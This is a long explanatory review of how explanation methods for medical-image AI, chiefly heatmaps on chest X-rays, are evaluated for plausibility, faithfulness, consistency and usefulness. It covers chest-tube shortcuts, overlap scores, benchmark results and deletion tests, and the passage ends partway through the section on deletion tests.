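# Measuring whether an AI explanation helps clinicians read medical images

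## What an explanation of an image reading is, and four things to measure about it

Software that reads medical images takes an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram and outputs a label or a probability, such as an 80% chance that a lung has collapsed. Most of these systems are deep neural networks, whose output depends on millions of learned numbers that no clinician could usefully inspect. Developers therefore often pair the model with an explanation method, which gives an account of why the model produced a particular output for a particular image. The most common account is a heatmap (or saliency map), an overlay that colours each part of the image by how much it is supposed to have influenced the output.

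Researchers have proposed many ways to judge such explanations but have not settled on one. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a survey of diagnostic studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, 179 included an explanation method, and only one used a formal measure of how good the explanations were.

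### A collapsed lung and a chest tube

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be fatal. A common treatment is a chest tube (also called a drain), which a doctor passes through the chest wall to let the air out. On an X-ray, radiologists recognise the condition by the thin edge of the lung where it has come away from the wall. The tube is much easier to spot than this edge.

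Wollek, Graf and colleagues trained a classifier on four public collections of chest X-rays and examined the heatmaps for its pneumothorax predictions (*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, 2023). On some images, the heatmaps from two explanation methods both highlighted the chest tube instead of the pneumothorax.

The fault is probably in the classifier, though a radiologist might blame the heatmap. Evidence for this comes from experiments without heatmaps. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the test images of a large public collection and found a chest tube in 80% of those with a pneumothorax. A publicly available classifier reached an AUC of 0.94 on the pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.77 on those without. (AUC is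 the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Most patients without a tube have not yet been treated, so the classifier did worse on the group that a missed diagnosis would harm most.

That gap could also arise because doctors favour tubes for larger collapses, which are easier to see. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, accounted for this by sorting 3,062 X-rays by the size of the pneumothorax and the presence of a tube. One of their prototype classifiers could not distinguish pneumothoraces without tubes from X-rays that showed a tube and no pneumothorax, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. When the pneumothorax X-rays had tubes and the others did not, its AUC rose as high as 0.856, a difference that size can't explain.

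A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the disease, is called a shortcut. This one has persisted, though its strength varies. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with tubes and 0.77 without on a second public collection. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the tested models, which learn from images and text together, did better on images with tubes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found a much smaller gap for a model of this type, 0.840 against 0.812. They also inspected five images automatically labeled "no tube" and saw a tube in three, so the exact size of such gaps may be unreliable. Researchers still use the tube to test methods for removing shortcuts, as in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026).

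None of this proves that a particular heatmap is accurate for a particular patient, but it does make a heatmap over the tube believable. If the classifier did get its output from the tube, that heatmap is a correct explanation of the model, but no radiologist would accept it as a reason for the diagnosis.

### The forms an explanation can take

Heatmaps are the most common type of explanation, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also catalogues others that use examples, concepts or text. The chest tube would appear differently in each.

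Grad-CAM is among the most widely used ways to make a heatmap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it for ordinary photographs in *Grad-CAM* (2016). A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of filters, and the last of these layers produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score y for a class such as "pneumothorax" would change if each cell of each feature map Aₖ changed slightly. It averages these values, written ∂y/∂Aₖ, within each map to get that map's weight, αₖ. It then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero, which gives the heatmap max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ). Software then stretches the heatmap over the image.

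The result is coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measures 14 by 14 cells, so one cell spans 2.5 cm on a film 35 cm wide. But in 40% of the one-sided pneumothoraces that Rueckel and colleagues used for testing, the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm.

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of the original that would get a different output. For a classifier that depends on the tube, the "healthy" copy may simply lack the tube. *DeCoDEx* (2024) reports a similar result on chest X-rays with artefacts that correlated with disease, where a baseline method mostly altered the artefact and left the disease alone. A second model has to generate the counterfactual, and it can add associations of its own. In *PRISM* (2025), an instruction to remove an enlarged heart also removed the patient's pacemaker, while an instruction to remove fluid around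 the lungs left it in place. The image generator linked the heart to the pacemaker, and a diagnostic classifier may or may not do the same.

An explanation by similar case shows the clinician other images that the model treats as alike. For the tube-dependent classifier, these would presumably be images of patients with tubes. An explanation by named concept starts from a term clinicians already use, such as "chest tube". Someone collects example images of chest tubes, finds the corresponding direction in the model's internal features, and calculates how often moving the features in that direction raises the pneumothorax score.

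A written rationale is text, usually from a model that handles both images and language. Such a model can describe a visible lung edge when it based its answer on the tube. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that these texts may be rationalisations after the fact, however well they read.

### Plausibility, faithfulness, consistency and usefulness

Four properties come up repeatedly in this literature under different names. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents an evaluation framework built on them.

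Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a human expert would point to. Researchers usually score it against a reference annotation, which is an outline or box that experts have drawn around the finding. The heatmap over the tube is implausible, but it might still score above zero. The tube often ends in the space where the air has collected, so a coarse blob centred on the tube can overlap the outlined pneumothorax by chance.

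Faithfulness (or fidelity) is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. The tube heatmap is faithful but not plausible. If a heatmap for the same classifier coloured the edge of the lung instead, any radiologist would approve of it, but it would be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the user has no reason to doubt it. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. If they are right, a panel of radiologists' approval of a heatmap is evidence only that it is plausible.

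Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the image, the training run or the settings change in ways that should not matter. A heatmap over the tube can be consistent, because a little noise or a slight rotation leaves the tube just as easy to see. An explanation method that coloured the top third of both lungs on every X-ray would also be consistent, even though its output would have nothing to do with the model.

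Deciding what "should not matter" is hard, especially for training runs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests assume two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. The chest tube example is a good reason to doubt this. If 80% of the pneumothoraces in a test set appear with a tube, a classifier that finds tubes and one that finds lung edges will agree on most of the positive images. A faithful method should give the two classifiers different heatmaps, but a consistency score would penalize it for doing so.

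Usefulness is whether clinicians do their task better or faster with the explanation than without it. The implausible heatmap may be quite useful by this measure, because a reader who sees that the output rests on a tube can discount it. Participants in the study by Wollek and colleagues said afterwards that the heatmaps had helped them notice the model's attention to tubes. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a classifier mistook a port (an implanted device for giving drugs) for a mass. The counterfactual image exposed the mistake by shrinking the port.

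The same tube heatmap could also do harm by leading a reader to dismiss a correct finding, since some patients with a tube still have air in the chest. If the system shows heatmaps only with positive results, they won't help an untreated patient whom the classifier misses.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting random content words in a text when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlighting would have no connection with how the model works. The radiological equivalent would be a heatmap that falls somewhere on the lungs when the classifier is right and on the border of the film when it is wrong. Better readings would therefore show that an explanation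 helps, but not whether it is faithful.

### Three levels of evidence

How much a measurement can establish depends on who takes part and what they do. The usual scheme, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), has three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. For the chest X-ray, radiologists would read cases with and without heatmaps while researchers counted the missed and falsely reported pneumothoraces. Experiments of this kind, called reader studies in radiology, take the most resources, since they use experts' time and are easy to design badly. They also give the strongest evidence, because they measure performance on the task the explanation is meant to help with. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened or partial version of the task to attract more volunteers. They also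 ask for a demanding comparison with how much an explanation from another human would have helped.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Participants, who need no medical training, might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the image and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Researchers can recruit far more people for far less money and control the conditions more tightly. These studies test general qualities, such as whether people can take in an explanation under time pressure, and the results apply to the clinic only if the simplified task keeps the important features of the clinical one. For example, a layperson could learn to predict "pneumothorax" whenever a tube is visible without knowing what a pneumothorax looks like.

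Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people to score an explanation, and the score is called a proxy metric. A computer can score thousands of heatmaps overnight and repeat this for each new method, without approval from an ethics board. Taken alone, these scores are the weakest evidence about whether an explanation helps users. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functionally-grounded evaluation mainly when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or property in question, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical.

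Once experts have drawn their reference annotations, a computer can score plausibility, faithfulness and consistency, but according to *Evaluating Explainability*, only studies with medical professionals can assess usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed how to choose proxies for particular real-world tasks as an open problem. They proposed a large table of users' measured performance, with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, so that researchers could learn what makes a method suit a task. They conceded that the table would be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

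Wollek and colleagues provided a few entries for such a table. They compared Grad-CAM with a heatmap method that uses the internal attention weights of their classifier, and the attention-based method did better on every computed score, often by a wide margin. For example, on a similarity index where 1 means identical, heatmaps from separate training runs scored 0.57 with the attention-based method and 0.12 with Grad-CAM. Then one experienced radiologist and two residents read 160 X-rays, first with the model's prediction alone and again with a heatmap added. Their detection of pneumothorax did not improve with Grad-CAM heatmaps and rose from 61% to 64% with the attention-based ones, a gain of three detections in 135 readings. The method with the better scores also had the better reading results, but a difference of three detections is weak evidence, and the readers always saw the heatmap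 on their second look at the image.

Proxy metrics are easy to measure, and most comparisons of explanation methods rely on them. Which of them, if any, predict whether clinicians will read images better?

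## Overlap with radiologists' annotations

The most common proxy metric compares a heatmap with a region that experts have marked on the same image. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI), cite a count from a systematic review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). Of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and tested it quantitatively, 68 scored its plausibility, more than used any of the review's other eleven criteria. The comparison is easy to make once the annotations exist, and radiologists understand it immediately, but the scores are harder to interpret than they seem.

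### From heatmap to score

A heatmap gives every pixel a number, while a reference annotation only separates inside from outside. To compare the two, researchers pick a threshold and keep the pixels above it, which leaves a binary region. The threshold may be a fixed fraction of the map's range (half is common) or a value tuned for each finding on separate images. If H is the highlighted region and R the reference annotation, the intersection over union is

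IoU = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

where the bars count pixels. A perfect match scores 1 and two regions that never touch score 0. Some studies report the Dice coefficient, 2|H ∩ R| / (|H| + |R|), which ranks any two regions in the same order but gives larger numbers.

Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels. One heatmap highlights 400 pixels and contains the whole lesion, so its IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. Another highlights 100 pixels and covers half the lesion. It shares 50 pixels with the lesion, and together they cover 150, so its IoU is 0.33. The second heatmap scores higher although it leaves out half the lesion, and a radiologist worried about missing something might well prefer the first. A region ρ times the size of the lesion cannot score above 1/ρ.

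The hit rate needs no threshold. For each of N annotated findings, hᵢ is 1 if the heatmap's strongest pixel falls inside the reference annotation and 0 if it falls outside, and

hit rate = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

This measure ignores all but one pixel of the heatmap, and it makes large findings easy to hit by chance. If an outline covers a fifth of the image, a random point will fall inside it one time in five.

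A third convention is to draw a box around the highlighted region and calculate the share of boxes whose IoU passes a cut-off. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), a chest X-ray dataset, treats 0.3 as the minimum clinically meaningful overlap, while Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, reports results at four cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.75.

Qiu also measured how much the heatmap threshold matters, using 984 boxes that radiologists drew on ChestX-ray14, a large public collection. Raising the threshold on the same Grad-CAM heatmaps from 50% to 65% of each map's range shrank the typical box from 2.8 to 1.4 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 barely changed, from 57% to 58%, but the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 12% to 5%.

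The rule for drawing the box can matter even more. Qiu's method, PACE, produces scattered highlights. At the 0.1 cut-off, it scored 64% to Grad-CAM's 57% when the software boxed only the largest highlighted patch, but 44% to Grad-CAM's 56% when the software drew one box around all the patches. Papers often leave out such choices, and without them readers can't compare two published scores.

### The CheXlocalize benchmark

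Most later work builds on *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022). The study used X-rays from the validation and test sets of CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on these X-rays, and their outlines, released as CheXlocalize, serve as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the reference, calculated in the same way as a heatmap's, give a human benchmark.

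Grad-CAM did best overall of the seven explanation methods the team tested, but it did 24.0% worse than the human benchmark on mean IoU and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and generally wider for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. However, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus instead of air) and atelectasis (lung tissue that has partly collapsed).

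That last result partly reflects how the radiologists drew their outlines. Qiu found that the benchmark group's outlines were typically 68% of the size of the reference outlines, although both groups had the same instructions. An outline of that size would score only 0.68 even if it lay entirely inside the reference. The benchmark radiologists therefore lost points for drawing smaller outlines, while the larger reference outlines may have raised the scores of broad Grad-CAM regions.

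IoU and hit rate can also rank two methods in opposite orders. For pneumothorax, Saporta and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM had a higher mean IoU than DeepLIFT (0.213 versus 0.084) but a lower hit rate (0.392 versus 0.801). DeepLIFT traces the output back to individual pixels by comparing the image with a neutral one. The rankings probably differ because Grad-CAM's maps are coarser. A pneumothorax is often a thin crescent, so a coarse highlight can cover part of it but peak outside it. A fine-grained map can have its brightest pixel inside the crescent while its other highlights are scattered across the image.

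The sample behind this reversal is small. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, counted 16 pneumothoraces among the 720 X-rays they used from the same collection. The reversal shows that the two measures can disagree badly, but it is weak evidence about which method locates a pneumothorax better.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

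CheXlocalize is still the usual test. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applies its hit rate to general-purpose vision-language models and compares their scores with the 2022 results for humans and Grad-CAM.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, changed the classifier instead of the explanation method. Their network cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square without seeing the others, and averages the scores. The heatmap simply displays the squares' scores, so it accounts exactly for how much each square added to the output. The restriction cost almost no accuracy on the ten CheXlocalize findings, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908 for the same kind of network reading the whole image. The mean hit rate rose from 0.376 with Grad-CAM to 0.485, against 0.814 for the radiologists. Results for single findings varied widely:

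| Finding | Radiologists | MedicalPatchNet | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.482 | 0.516 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.269 | 0.376 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.564 | 0.216 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.195 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 0.814 | 0.485 | 0.376 |

The consolidation row is relevant to the 2022 result because the benchmark radiologists put their point inside the reference outline only about half the time, so matching them there is not much of an achievement. The margins of error for pneumothorax are very wide, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1 for MedicalPatchNet.

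Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that relates image patches to each other through attention weights) at one American hospital. They tested the networks' Grad-CAM maps there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the Stanford findings that had a human benchmark, the hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. On the Hanoi images, it was 0.327 for the convolutional network and 0.224 for the vision transformer.

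Scores can be even lower outside chest radiology. Diabetic retinopathy leaves bleeds, fatty deposits and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the smallest blood vessels) in the retina. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compared heatmaps with expert outlines of these lesions on 49 photographs that their model had classified correctly. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Grad-CAM reached a mean IoU of 0.068 and HiResCAM, a variant with finer detail, reached 0.070. Grad-CAM's strongest pixel fell on a lesion in 6 of the 49 images, but never on a microaneurysm. HiResCAM's fell on a lesion in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

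Resolution explains some of this. The model's grid has 16 by 16 cells over an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 196 pixels. A heatmap that highlighted only the cell containing a four-pixel lesion would have an IoU of 4/196, or 0.02. This method would therefore give an IoU near zero for microaneurysms even if the classifier relied only on them. The hit rates are more worrying, because combining the lesions gives the heatmap many targets to hit.

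### Leaving out the wrong outputs

Saporta and colleagues computed IoU only for true positives, where the finding is present and the heatmap highlights something. This restriction is natural because a healthy image has no outline to compare with, but it leaves out the cases in which a reader most needs help. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms, depending on the hospital and the model. An IoU computed only for true positives does not cover the heatmaps for those false alarms.

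Wienholt and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which cases they averaged over. On true positives alone, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) scored higher than MedicalPatchNet, at 0.238 against 0.168. When they added false positives and false negatives, MedicalPatchNet scored higher, at 0.069 against 0.054. They prefer the wider average because it penalises highlights on patients without the finding.

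Every added case scores zero because one of the two regions is empty. The wider average therefore mixes two abilities, placing the highlight well and highlighting nothing when nothing is there. A method can rise in this ranking without locating any lesion more accurately. Reporting the overlap on true positives alongside the rate of false highlights would measure the two abilities separately.

### Whose fault a low score is

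A heatmap's score depends on both the classifier and the explanation method. Grad-CAM's hit rate for pneumothorax was 0.392 with the classifier of Saporta and colleagues and 0.195 with that of Wienholt and colleagues, though the small number of cases may account for part of the difference. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* quotes an earlier warning that heatmap quality depends on both the classifier's performance and the method.

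Other evidence sometimes suggests why a score is low. Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers that were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837 at their own hospital, but had very different hit rates. For the transformer, Grad-CAM agreed poorly with two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. Grad-CAM is therefore the more likely cause of the transformer's low hit rate.

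When MedicalPatchNet's heatmap is strongest away from the lesion, the problem is probably in the classifier, because the heatmap is an exact breakdown of the output by square and the strongest square is the one that contributed most. Wienholt and colleagues show a false positive for pneumothorax in which MedicalPatchNet and three other explanation methods all highlighted a chest tube. An overlap score would count all four heatmaps as failures, although they correctly exposed a shortcut.

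A heatmap can also score well simply because chest X-rays all have much the same layout. Qiu tested for this by moving the box from each heatmap elsewhere, for instance to the centre of the film, while keeping its size. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box met the most lenient criterion every time. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so the hit rate of 0.964 that Chapagai and colleagues found for this condition at their training hospital is less impressive than it seems.

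On the seven other findings with boxes in ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat their own moved boxes on only two to four, depending on the network and the overlap measure. On CheXlocalize, they did so on two or three of eight to ten findings, while the benchmark radiologists did so on four to seven of seven or eight. Radiologists can pass this test, but ordinary heatmaps mostly fail it. Much of a published overlap score without such a control probably reflects anatomy alone.

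### When the reference is uncertain

Every overlap score is calculated as if the annotation were correct. In ChestX-ray14, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the label that software had extracted from the written report, so no one can check how closely a second radiologist would have agreed.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, compared the heatmaps of two AI models with boxes that two radiologists drew on the mammograms of 856 women with breast cancer. The radiologists each had over 20 years of experience, knew that every case contained a cancer, and had the pathology reports. The team sorted the cases into four levels by how closely the two radiologists' boxes agreed. The heatmaps matched the boxes best where the radiologists agreed almost perfectly, and the match became steadily worse as their agreement fell.

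Some of that decline is unavoidable, as no heatmap can match two boxes in different places. However, both models also detected fewer of the cancers on which the radiologists disagreed. Detection does not depend on the boxes, so these lesions were probably harder for the models as well. A low overlap score on such a case could reflect either a poor heatmap or a doubtful reference.

A heatmap could also highlight the same areas as radiologists' annotations and still leave its readers with different ideas of what the model had found. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists heatmaps for 20 lung CT scans and asked them to describe the highlighted areas in the terms of an ordinary report. The radiologists agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 areas.

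One remedy is to keep the radiologists' disagreement in the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about language models, argues that plausibility measures should accept several valid human explanations instead of one. For images, that could mean scoring a heatmap against each radiologist's outline separately and reporting the spread next to the radiologists' agreement with one another. The human benchmark in CheXlocalize partly does this, but it still treats one group as right. When Qiu swapped the roles of the two groups, the human outlines beat their own moved boxes on only four of eight findings, down from seven.

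### Findings without a location

Some outputs have no region to outline. CheXlocalize covers ten of CheXpert's fourteen labels and omits "no finding", among others, but a clinician may still want to know why the software called a film normal.

For other findings, the area to mark is a matter of convention. Radiologists call a heart enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and they usually outline the whole heart. A classifier may rely on the heart's edges, which show its width. Wienholt and colleagues regard both as reasonable, but a heatmap that highlights only the edges scores poorly against an outline of the whole heart. This may account for much of the gap in the table above, where the radiologists hit the enlarged heart 97% of the time and Grad-CAM 38%.

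Congestion of the lungs is harder still, because it often appears as an enlarged heart together with hazy areas on both sides. The hit rate uses only one point, which cannot represent this combination. Shortcuts can also be spread across the image. If a classifier recognises the contrast processing of one manufacturer's machines, an accurate heatmap would be roughly even across the film and would overlap poorly with any lesion.

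### Eye movements as a reference

Tracking radiologists' eyes while they read would give a reference without anyone having to draw on the images. An eye tracker records fixations (where the eye rests on a point), saccades (quick jumps between fixations) and the scanpath (the sequence of fixations and saccades). Researchers can turn the time spent on each area into a map and compare it with the model's heatmap. *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion* reviews the uses of eye-tracking data in radiology.

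*Seeing through experts' eyes* describes gaze recordings from five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays. When the researchers divided the X-rays into a 4 by 4 grid, they found that the radiologists looked longest at the four central cells, which contain the heart and much of the lungs. The radiologists' gaze patterns also correlated strongly with each other. This consistency is encouraging for using gaze as a reference, but it raises the same problem that Qiu found with boxes. If everyone looks mainly at the middle of every X-ray, a heatmap centred on the middle will match their gaze well regardless of what the model did.

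Gaze data also include areas that readers search but don't use as evidence. A careful reader spends time on healthy lung to rule out abnormalities, and may recognise an obvious tube at a glance. The gaze data used to grade heatmaps have to come from readers who have not seen the AI's output, in case it draws their eyes. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study, with three radiologists and 180 X-rays, designed to find out which parts of a reader's visual search change when the software displays boxes. For now, gaze seems better suited to studying readers than to grading heatmaps.

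### Whether plausibility should count at all

The objections so far concern how to measure plausibility, but Jin and colleagues argue that it should not be a criterion at all. They compare an explanation method to a microscope, because its job is to show what is inside the model. They therefore argue that an explanation should be judged against the model's actual decision process, not against a radiologist's outline, which answers a different question. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, a 2022 paper on scoring methods, similarly notes in its section on plausibility that the prior knowledge behind these scores is independent of the model.

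Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary classifier that detects fractures only from the letter "R" or "L" at the edge of the film. One explanation method always highlights the letter, and another highlights bones at random. The second method gets the better overlap score because it sometimes highlights a fracture, even though its highlights are unrelated to how the classifier works.

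Qiu's experiments include a real counterpart, a map made without using the classifier. It compares each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays and highlights whatever is unusual. At an IoU cut-off of 0.1, it succeeded on 50% of boxes, averaged over findings, compared with 48% for a standard class activation map and 53% for Grad-CAM. An overlap score evidently doesn't show whether a map explains the classifier.

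Jin and colleagues worry most about misleading explanations, their term for plausible explanations of wrong outputs. If developers choose explanation methods for their plausibility, the explanations will be more convincing whether the output is right or wrong, and clinicians will accept more outputs of both kinds. Two theorems in the paper describe how this affects the combined accuracy of a person and an AI system.

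The plausibility of an explanation helps only if it is higher when the AI is right. In a simplified example, the AI is right 80% of the time, the radiologist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The radiologist accepts the AI's output when the explanation is convincing and otherwise relies on their own reading. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong outputs, and the radiologist accepts 90% of each, the combined accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%. Changing the acceptance rate only moves the result between 70% and 80%, so the pair can't be more accurate than the AI alone. If the radiologist instead accepts 90% of the right outputs but only 40% of the wrong ones, the combined accuracy rises to 86%.

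Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest instead of the background, and tested whether this separated correct flags from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The transformer's maps scored between 0.52 and 0.54. The classifiers' confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector never helped noticeably, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse.

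Checking that a heatmap concentrates on the chest is a weak test of plausibility, since a heatmap on the wrong part of a lung would pass. Requiring overlap with the lesion would be stricter, but in a false alarm there is no lesion to overlap with. The evidence is therefore indirect, though it suggests that the condition for beating the AI alone is often not met.

By contrast, *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility the most fundamental property of an explanation and a necessary condition for every use of one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps it as a requirement because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. The clinical argument for plausibility is that a radiologist has to check the output against the image. A heatmap that ignores the lesion doesn't show them where to look, and one that covers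 half the chest is little better. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position and calls for both plausibility and faithfulness.

The reply is right that clinicians need to know where a suspected lesion is, but "necessary for every use" goes too far. Participants in the study by Wollek and colleagues said that heatmaps had helped them notice the classifier's attention to chest tubes, which heatmaps confined to the lesion could not have done. Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as an intermediate step, rewarding methods whose explanations look convincing when the output is right and unconvincing when it is wrong.

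Much of the dispute comes from using the same heatmap both to show where a lesion is and to show what the classifier used. Overlap is a fair measure for the first purpose, but heatmaps then need to be compared with networks trained on outlines or boxes. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) found that eight heatmap methods located abnormalities less well than such networks. For the second purpose, good overlap means little until another test has connected the heatmap to the classifier. For example, PACE tracked the classifier least closely of the three methods Qiu compared, but under its usual box rule it had the best overlap at lenient cut-offs.

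## Removing the highlighted pixels to test faithfulness

If a classifier diagnoses a pneumothorax from a chest tube, covering the tube should lower its confidence, while covering a patch of shoulder should not. Researchers can therefore test whether a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, without a radiologist's outline, by covering the highlighted pixels and measuring how the output changes. *EvalAttAI* (2023) calls the best-known version, deletion, the most widely used test of faithfulness for heatmaps.

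### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the usual form of the test in *RISE*. They wanted a measure that, unlike an overlap score, did not depend on human expectations.

In the deletion test, software divides the image into patches (or single pixels) and ranks them by their value in the heatmap. It covers the top-ranked patches, reruns the classifier and records its confidence in the original label, then repeats this with the next patches until the whole image is covered. Plotting confidence against the share of the image covered gives a curve. If the heatmap ranked the patches correctly, confidence drops early and the area under the curve is small.

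Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.9 on the whole image and then 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 after the software has removed 25, 50, 75 and 100% of it. Each strip under the curve is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the confidences at its two ends:

area = 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375

For insertion, the software starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the patches, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas because a classifier can classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

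Summarizing a whole curve by the area under it leaves out the curve's shape. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares its own heatmaps with those from occlusion, an older method. The new method had the better area on both tests, but the occlusion curves were steeper at first, and the new method overtook them only after about 20% of the pixels had been removed. Occlusion might be more useful to a clinician who glances at the brightest part of a heatmap.

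Researchers also stop the test at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies remove every pixel but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which applies both tests to a model that handles images and text, reports separate results at 5%, 15% and 30%. This avoids the problem of crossing curves but produces three numbers instead of one.

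### Why random order is the baseline

An area of 0.375 is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the classifier's initial confidence and on how much that confidence falls when any patches are removed. If removing patches in random order gives confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.1, the area is 0.59, and the heatmap clearly highlights patches that matter more than most. But the heatmap would be no better than chance at highlighting important patches if random order also gave an area of about 0.38.

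Heatmaps often do no better than a random mask on the deletion test. This was true of most of the methods tested on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022).

Random removal can be done in more than one way, however. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and trained new networks on what remained. The networks were 71% accurate when the missing half was scattered pixels, but only 28% when it was a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so scattered gaps destroy less of it. Scattered removal is therefore too easy a baseline for a method like Grad-CAM to beat, because removing its broad highlights takes out solid blocks of the image.

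### What a black patch does to a classifier

A more serious fault affects both the heatmap and the baseline. The classifier was trained on complete images, so its confidence may fall simply because an image with black squares on it is unlike any of them.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. A network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly got 0.5% right after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. But new networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

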